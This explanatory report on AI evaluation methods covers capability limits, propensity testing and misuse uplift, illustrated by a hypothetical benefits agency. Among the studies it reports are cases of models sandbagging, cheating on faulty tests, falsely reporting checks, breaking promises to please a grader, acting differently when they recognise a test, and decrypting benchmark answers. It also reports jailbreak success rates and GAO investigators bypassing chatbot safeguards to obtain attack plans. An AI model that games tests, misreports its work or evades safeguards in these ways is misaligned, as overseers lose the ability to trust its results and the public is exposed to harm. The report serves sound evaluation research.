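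Testers can learn more from each attempt by choosing a better test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a procedure that draws harmful output from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. One clean result, meaning an attempt that draws no harmful output, divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If a list of fixed prompts drew harmful output from the dangerous model once in a thousand tries and from the acceptable model once in two thousand, testers would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds as much.

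Easy tests are better than hard ones for showing the limits of what a model can do. A model that can't exploit a well-known flaw with published instructions probably can't discover a new one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, notes that evaluators may treat a poor score on a very easy test as a clear sign of weakness. Failure on a very hard test is much less useful, since a fairly dangerous model might fail it too. Success is simpler to interpret than failure, because one break-in that the testers can reproduce proves that the model can do it, but even many failed attempts can't rule out every possible method.

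### When the score misleads

Leaked test answers raise scores. McFadyen and colleagues warn that newer models may have trained on some of the public FrontierMath problems. A leak is a problem when the test sets a floor on ability, because the agent may have memorised the practice claims and still struggle with new ones. When the test sets a ceiling, the error is on the side of caution, because the model looks more able than it is.

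Differences between the test and the real task can raise or lower a model's score. The test may use clean scans of payslips, for example, while real claimants send crooked photographs. Telling a model whether its answer is correct is realistic in a hacking test, because a real hacker can see whether the attack worked. It is unrealistic in a test of handling benefits claims, because an AI agent doing that work usually gets no such feedback.

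The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a test is saturated when most models score near the top, so it no longer separates them well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) dropped four of its 56 benchmarks because the best model scored barely higher than the median model. A saturated test can still support a floor for easy work, but not a ceiling, because a nearly perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could do.

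Models may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that this could lead developers to release dangerous models with too few safeguards, because many companies add them only when a model's test results reach a capability threshold. According to *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), researchers have shown that leading models can do badly on selected tests when instructed to, and some have underperformed strategically without being told to.

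Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test will score about as well as chance, so a much lower score suggests that they know the right answers and are avoiding them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that small language models told to do badly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. Other researchers have recovered hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights, but this requires access to the weights.

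*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a more capable model can behave exactly as a less capable one would. Tests of behaviour alone therefore set an upper limit on a model's ability only if it performed as well as it could, which is an assumption about its tendencies.

### A capability score passing as a safety score

Some benchmarks described as measuring safety mostly measure ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how common this was. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. They used this combination, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as each model's capability score.

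Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models on each safety benchmark and compared that ranking with the models' ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% means the order is the same, and −100% means it is reversed. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. In the table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

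| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Answering correctly when the text settles the question | 76.8% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get round refusals | −31.4% |
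| BBQ, ambiguous | Avoiding stereotypes when the text doesn't settle the question | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability. A developer could train a bigger model and present the rise in its ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". They criticised Google DeepMind for reporting the disambiguated half of BBQ as a safety metric, although BBQ included those questions only as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

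An improvement on a safety benchmark can be worthwhile even when scores correlate strongly with capability. If a more capable agent gives claimants fewer false answers, they benefit whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues argued that such problems will probably shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on the problems that won't. Strongly negative correlations matter too. WMDP tests dangerous knowledge and counts fewer correct answers as safer, so more capable models do worse because they know more. Uplift trials are needed to test whether that knowledge would help anyone build a weapon.

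Later studies have mostly confirmed the problem, but they also make the remedy more complicated. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy and found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models and found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tracked ability more closely than they tracked other benchmarks for the same property. For example, one question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" out of prejudice or because it reasons badly, and BBQ accuracy did track reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial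 model.

Even the choice of scoring formula can decide whether a benchmark seems to measure ability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. The official score correlated at 0.76 with MMLU, the multiple-choice exam that FedRAMP once considered using, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly correlated at only 0.16. The official formula also had a more basic flaw, since a program that labelled every record "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

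Benchmarks that don't track ability don't seem to all measure a single quality called safety. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compares nine that had passed the 2024 test and finds that many correlate very little with one another, apart from the three on jailbreaks.

### What the vendor should put in writing

A capability claim has to specify the model version, the task, what counted as success, and the tools, budget, training and number of tries the testers allowed. It also has to give the number of trials and the resulting limit. STREAM asks developers to state whether a score could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks an ability, which scores would count as evidence for each conclusion, and whether they chose those scores before running the test.

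For the benefits agency, a floor might be stated like this: "With the agency's own tools and one try per payslip, this version correctly read all 300 payslips in a random sample from last month, so we are 95% confident that it reads at least 99% of such payslips correctly." A ceiling would need different evidence: "With code tools, 50 million tokens per attempt and fine-tuning on public hacking exercises, this version failed all 3,000 attempts to break into a copy of the payment software. If the attempts were independent and the model used its full ability, we are 95% confident that its success rate under these conditions is below 0.1%." That claim would not cover an attacker with better tools.

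Neither statement covers what the model will do. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, scores knowledge and refusal separately because a model may have hazardous knowledge and still refuse to share it. The agency also cannot infer behaviour from ability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between ability and a general score for good behaviour, which leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. *PropensityBench* (2025), which uses different scenarios and a different measure of ability, reports a correlation of about 0.10.

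## Will a model behave in use as it behaved in testing?

Ability is at best a rough guide to behaviour, so the benefits agency needs separate evidence of how the agent tends to act. A propensity is a rate over a stated range of situations, and changing the mix of situations can change the rate. Suppose the agent reports checks it never made on 1% of ordinary claims, but on 20% of claims that arrive while the tax database is down. A tester who uses equal numbers of each will measure a rate of 10.5%. If the database is down for 2% of real claims, the rate in use will be about 1.4%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues complain that propensity tests often produce a single figure that depends on the benchmark's mix of situations.

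The agency's own instructions can change the rate too. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues shifted their models' tendencies with instructions alone, and the measured tendencies usually followed the instructions closely. A vendor's test results may not hold if the agency rewrites the prompt.

### The gap between test and use

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) divided tests for such risks into two kinds. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations test whether it has the propensity to. They wanted developers to treat any model capable of extreme harm as highly dangerous, and to deploy it only with very strong evidence that it would behave safely.

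Shevlane and colleagues expected evidence of how a model will behave to be harder to get than evidence of what it can do. A model may say in a test that it wouldn't object to being shut down, but that reveals little about what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They recommended testing in as many settings as possible, concentrating on those most likely to expose a failure, and studying how behaviour carries over from one setting to another. They also warned that a model might recognise an evaluation and behave well on purpose.

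Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, turn this worry into a formula. P_T is the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions, P_D is the rate in conditions like real use, and the differential is

ED = P_T − P_D

A pooled score can't show this difference, however many runs it includes. Over an equal mix of testing and use, a model that behaves well in every test and never in use scores 50%, and so does a model that behaves well half the time in both. The differential is 1 for the first model and 0 for the second.

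In one worked example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and its developer claims a real rate below 10%. If other evidence suggests that test conditions suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25% and the claim is false. It would still be true that the model *can* scheme. The tests are weaker evidence of how often it does, though they may still give an upper or lower limit if the assessor knows whether testing raises or lowers the rate.

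### Staged scenarios

The oldest method is to put the model in an invented situation where it could do something wrong and watch what it does. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't finish. An agent cheated if, for example, it wrote code that simply returned the wrong answer the test expected.

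GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the models on Amazon's government cloud, cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. When the instructions included one more sentence, explaining that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without it. The 7% rate therefore describes one model on one type of problem under one set of instructions.

Researchers can learn more by changing the situation systematically. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and measured how often 23 models took unauthorised actions. The six strategic features and the six non-strategic ones explained about the same amount of the models' behaviour. A scenario's incidental details can evidently matter a lot, so a rate measured in one scenario is a poor guide to the rate in another.

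### Automated audits

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so developers now have other models write them. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describes how Petri, a widely used tool from Anthropic, does this. An auditor model invents a situation and writes everything the model being tested sees, including the user's messages and the replies from tools. The tested model responds, and a judge model scores the transcript.

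In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for the worst thing the target did in it. For attempts to get round refusals, 1 meant a clear refusal and 8 or more meant concrete help with something harmful. This is a good way to find faults but a bad way to estimate how often they will occur, because the auditor is trying to provoke them and most real claimants aren't. Results can also depend on the background material that researchers give the auditor.

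The situations invented for tests often look artificial. Anthropic examined its audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a judge found that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) tries to make audits more realistic by having the auditor continue the transcript of an actual session for several turns.

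### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* announced a method for forecasting a model's behaviour without invented situations. As Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, they take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. After the release, they repeat the count on real traffic and compare it with the forecast.

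The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older test, a set of deliberately difficult prompts, did so in 7. Most forecasts of the rate itself were within a factor of two to five of the real figure.

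For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better on average than assuming nothing would change. Its worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. That should worry the benefits agency, because an agent that marks payslips as checked without opening them has much the same fault. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the replay set-up and the real product, some of which they have since fixed.

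The forecasts also leave out the products that agencies buy. The main study excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, the two services OpenAI's FedRAMP certificate covers. It replayed only one reply per conversation, whereas an agent may take hundreds of steps, each depending on what its tools return.

For agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair wrongly chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model had the original session, a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious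 misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is decent evidence that Astra would behave better than Sol on similar coding work, but nobody can convert it into a rate of misbehaviour on benefit claims.

The agency could replay its own past claims, though, if it had the time and a way to imitate its databases. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average when they used older public data and 1.8 when they used OpenAI's recent data, so using the agency's own recent records should be worth the effort.

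### Faults too rare to see

A fault that occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance, 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, of appearing in a test of 1,000 conversations. In 10 million conversations, it will occur about 100 times. The table shows how slowly the chance of finding the fault rises with the size of the test, assuming that the conversations are independent and resemble real use.

| Conversations in the test | Chance of seeing the 1-in-100,000 fault at least once | If the test finds nothing: 95% upper limit on expected cases in 10 million conversations |
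|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 63% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 95% | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 30 |

Some faults are so serious that even 30 cases would be too many. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations probably wouldn't appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Importance sampling, a statistical method, can reduce the number of trials needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it by making an unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and correcting for the difference. Each harmful answer counts as p/q of a case, where p is the probability that the real model would give that answer and q is the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version gives an answer one time in ten and the real model one time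 in a million, each occurrence counts as one hundred-thousandth of a case. The estimate applies only to a particular prompt, so testers still have to know which prompts to try. Rare failures matter because, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes, even one-in-a-billion failures could be numerous with a billion people running agents continuously.

### When the model recognises the test

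All of these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way in tests and in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which was which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

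Conventional tests are especially easy for models to spot. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when asked, identified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests. It also identified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, which is the best argument for using replayed conversations. Models don't always mention their suspicions, so counting such remarks underestimates how often they suspect a test. Occasionally, a model identifies the exact test it is taking. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers.

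The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempted it to cheat. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's cheating only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one scenario, and peralice calls it very tentative.

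Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models made *worse* decisions in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. So some models may fail safety tests partly because they infer the wrong purpose for the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which adding or removing thoughts about being in a test had little or no effect on the answers of openly available models.

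An assessor therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a few points to every test result. The correction depends on the model and the test, and developers rarely publish it. cheema complains that in the Mythos 5.2 audits, Anthropic reported how often awareness shaped a choice, but not whether the choices became better or worse. In a statement about GPT-6 Astra quoted by the AI news publication Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research wrote that with so much awareness, low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment either way.

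### Models that side with the grader

A model might also behave well to earn a reward. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training strengthens whatever scores highly. A model that aims to score highly will behave the same as one that does what its developers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other these preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used training documents instead of a line in the prompt because a model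 might take such a line as a sign that it was being tested.

They tried this on two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its training. The earlier version broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78.

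These were unreleased versions without safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the coding tasks they tested. The released o3 may be much less likely to side with the grader. But the result shows why a clean record in graded tests is ambiguous. A benefits agent with this tendency could report its checks honestly when its honesty seemed to be scored, and cut corners when only the number of finished claims seemed to count.

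### One agent and many

Vaid's 7% cheating rate was for agents working alone. Vaid also gave agents a shared record of their teammates' code. Among Luna agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same as when agents worked alone, so nobody could have calculated the 94% from the 7%.

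Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, with one planted cheater and no labels on anyone's work, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12%.

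The effect didn't always appear. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents broke the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the numbers don't apply to benefit claims. But if the agency runs ten copies of its agent on shared files, it still needs to test the ten together.

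Other people's agents make the problem harder. Claimants may soon use their own agents to fill in the forms, and the agency can't know how those agents will behave. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that in such open settings an agent's tendencies can change with its surroundings, and tests based on past data become outdated. The less an organisation knows about those surroundings, the more it has to base its assessment on what the agent can do rather than what it tends to do.

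### Are staged scenarios too artificial?

Some researchers doubt that staged scenarios provide much evidence. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming, in which models secretly pursue goals of their own, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the AI research repeats some of the earlier errors of method and invites motivated reasoning, because most of the papers come from a small, close-knit group that expects very powerful AI soon. It doesn't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

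Good results are also less convincing when the test is artificial. Astra did well on one test, but *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that the situation was contrived and that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs.

Defenders of staged tests have improved the method in response to such criticism. *Propensity Inference*, for example, bases its conclusions on comparisons rather than on one striking transcript. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) begins with ordinary, realistic tasks that give the model little encouragement to misbehave, then adds pressure in controlled steps. Williams and colleagues, who have the most realistic method, still call conventional tests crucial for rare and severe failures. A model's actions in an artificial setting can also cause real harm, since the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a testing environment.

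The objection that test scenarios are contrived is strongest when applied to rates. If a model lies 40% of the time in a contrived scenario, that is no reason to expect it to lie in 40% of real conversations, or even in 4%. The objection is weaker when researchers compare results after changing only one thing, although a model that recognises the test may react to that change differently than it would in use. It barely weakens the claim that the model can lie without being told to.

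### What the vendor can promise

A vendor can now offer a numerical forecast for ordinary use. The benefits agency might accept a statement like this: "We replayed 100,000 of the agency's claims from the past three months, using this version, the agency's instructions and simulated databases. In 12 of them, the agent reported a check it hadn't made. This result applies to one agent working alone on similar claims."

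Allowing for chance alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 6 to 21 per 100,000. Forecasts of this kind can easily be wrong by a factor of five, so the agency should be ready for a rate of 60 per 100,000. It should also ask how the vendor detected false reports, because a grader that misses half of them will halve the measured rate.

No vendor can yet show that an agent will never do such a thing, or will do it less than once in 10 million claims. But the agency can check the forecast above by logging which records the agent opens and comparing them with the checks the agent reports. Within a few months, it can know whether the forecast of 12 was roughly right. It will have to repeat the check when the vendor changes the model.

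## How much would a system help someone who wants to do harm?

The agency's logs can show whether the agent reports its checks honestly, but not how useful the agent would be to a fraudster. A rough way to estimate a system's misuse potential is to multiply four quantities:

extra harm = N × a × (p₁ − p₀) × H

N is the number of people who would try to do the harm, and a is the share of them who can reach the system and get past its safeguards. Their chance of success is p₁ with the system and p₀ without it, so p₁ − p₀ is the uplift. H is the harm each success causes.

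Suppose 1,000 people a year would send the agency a false claim, and 5% of them would succeed on their own. The agent answers claimants' letters, and 40% of the fraudsters get it to reveal which wording gets a claim through, which raises their success rate to 20%. Each successful fraud costs the agency $8,000. The agent then adds 1,000 × 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.05) × $8,000 = $480,000 a year to the $400,000 that the agency would have lost anyway. The table shows how this invented figure changes under different circumstances with the same model.

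| Change in circumstances | Effect on the formula | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $480,000 |
| The vendor improves its filters and account checks | a falls from 40% to 10% | $120,000 |
| Only ten caseworkers can use the agent, and one is dishonest | N is 1 and a is 100% | $1,200 |
| A free chatbot already gives nearly the same advice | p₀ rises from 5% to 18% | $64,000 |
| The agency confirms payslips with employers | p₁ falls to 4% and p₀ to 1% | $96,000 |
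| Easier fraud attracts 500 more people, who apply only if the agent helps them | 200 more people apply, with p₀ at zero | $800,000 |

Real attacks depend on circumstances in the same way. In February 2026, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's investigative agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that the attacker got into devices with weak passwords and no second login check. The AI services would presumably have helped less against better defences.

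How much a system helps also depends on the user's own resources. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests how well models exploit software flaws. In one group of tasks, a DeepSeek model succeeded at 15 of 27 on its own, but at 26 of 27 when the testers gave it a proof of concept, a small demonstration that the flaw is real.

The formula is harder to use for catastrophes. An agency can estimate N and p₀ for benefit fraud from its own records, but so few people have tried to make a biological weapon that nobody can estimate either number with confidence. H could also be so large that even a tiny uplift would matter. Researchers therefore focus on p₁ − p₀, which they can measure on safer tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

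### Why a knowledge score isn't uplift

Knowledge tests are easy to run, so many developers start with them. One is WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Every model in the comparison scored higher, including Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and scored 53.2%.

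A knowledge test doesn't measure how much a model would help a beginner do harm. It involves no user, so it can't show whether a beginner would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer or have the skill to act on a right one. It also doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't, and a model may add almost nothing if the facts are already in a textbook. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of refusals in biology, points to a gap between models' scores on biology tests and what people manage to do in a laboratory with the models' help.

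### Two trials with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Neither group received written procedures or any laboratory training beyond safety.

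The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of these rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

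There were signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

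*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that in one of the trial's tasks, many people in the AI group failed because they used the wrong materials or method. People who read the trial as reassuring had argued that laboratory work depends on practical skill that text can't teach. The task had seemed to support them, because 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials appeared to have chosen the right ones, but only 12 finished. Their notebooks showed that 27 had used the wrong materials and four more had used the wrong method. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded.

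The models in the trial often gave wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites research in which current models could accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence about today's models, and only a new trial can show how much more they help.

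AI helped novices much more in a study of tasks done on computers, even with models from 2025. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets where the two were compared, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

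The models often did better alone than with a novice, which means many participants did not get the best results the models could give. Scale AI, whose researchers led the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, concluded that "model capability alone does not determine risk". Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

The two trials used many of the same models, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study only had to answer correctly, while those in the laboratory trial also had to keep cells alive. Tasks that end in a written plan fall somewhere in between. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists two trials from 2024 that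 found no significant uplift, while a later one reported uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Claude Sonnet 4. Anyone quoting an uplift figure should therefore specify the task, the participants and the models.

### What safeguard tests measure

Uplift matters only if people can get the help, which depends on the safeguards. A system's refusal rate, the share of requests it turns down, depends heavily on which requests the testers choose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports that the model QwQ-32B refused 3.3% of one set of harmful chemistry questions and 33.7% of another.

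A refusal can also come from the provider's filter rather than the model. *CyberDualEval* first checks whether the filter stopped a request, then whether the model refused it. When the filter catches a request to Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic's service sends it to the older Opus 5, and the benchmark counts this as a refusal. If another company offered the same model without the filter, the refusal rate could be much lower.

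Refusal rates show how a system responds to plain requests, but determined attackers rephrase their requests or disguise their purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single such attempt succeeds. In November 2026, for help with chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and a 95% chance against Neon.

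An attacker may not get 50 attempts, because providers also monitor accounts and close suspicious ones. Someone who lost access after five attempts would have only a 7% chance of succeeding against Astra, unless they could easily open another account. A resistance score is hard to interpret without knowing how quickly the provider notices repeated attempts.

Monitoring can also catch people whose requests look harmless one at a time. The news site Common Dreams quotes Anthropic as saying that sophisticated users can hide their intent in "interactions that look plausibly beneficial", though the overall pattern may reveal it. The gang that asks the benefits agent one reasonable question at a time would barely affect its refusal rate, but a reviewer who read all the questions together might become suspicious.

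Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* describes hacking operations by suspected state-backed groups, criminals and political activists, which its staff found and disrupted over six months. Such reports show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses. Some of those it catches will already have got the help they wanted.

### How GAO got past four chatbots' safeguards

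In November 2026, GAO released *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on its covert test of commercial chatbots. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the agency to describe how people could misuse such chatbots. GAO chose the four most used services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), investigators tested each service once, in April.

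All four services produced an attack plan in less than 12 hours. Each also refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators bypassed these safeguards with common techniques. GAO used research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander, to check that the plans were feasible. Its report doesn't reveal which service produced which plan.

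The companies told GAO that they use several layers of protection and have improved them since the test. Anthropic disputed the comparison between the models. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that, in another discussion, representatives of one company pointed out that a third of GAO's more than 300 prompts had received harmless answers, a third had been refused and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, replied that investigators had still got what they wanted.

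Safeguards may work on nearly all the prompts in a test, but an attacker needs only a few useful answers. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a system can resist someone who keeps trying.

GAO doesn't appear to have measured uplift. It acknowledged that the information "wasn't new", and reported that the chatbots had assembled it within hours rather than weeks or months. GAO could have tested that time saving by giving the same task to a second team with only a search engine, but its summary doesn't describe such a comparison. GAO showed that a persistent user could get past the safeguards in spring 2026, but not how much the user gained by doing so. It also ran the test only once per service, which isn't enough to show which company's safeguards were best or how often an ordinary user would succeed.

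GAO's method still suited Hassan's question. A single success disproves a claim that a safeguard stops everyone, and the companies couldn't prepare for the test because they didn't know about it. GAO could also repeat the test to check the companies' claims of improvement.

### What a chemistry score tells an agency

Scale AI published another test for government use in October 2026, under an agreement with CAISSI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes its 600 questions about laboratory chemistry, which could come from an honest researcher or from someone planning harm. More than 30 models were tested. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

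DualChem's human results are more useful for judging risk. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and about 48% with it. This is evidence that AI helps, but only with answering questions and only for people who already know some chemistry. An agency would also need to know whether the extra correct answers concern the steps that usually defeat would-be poisoners or steps they could already manage. Someone who gets the answers right must still find the ingredients and do the work without being caught.

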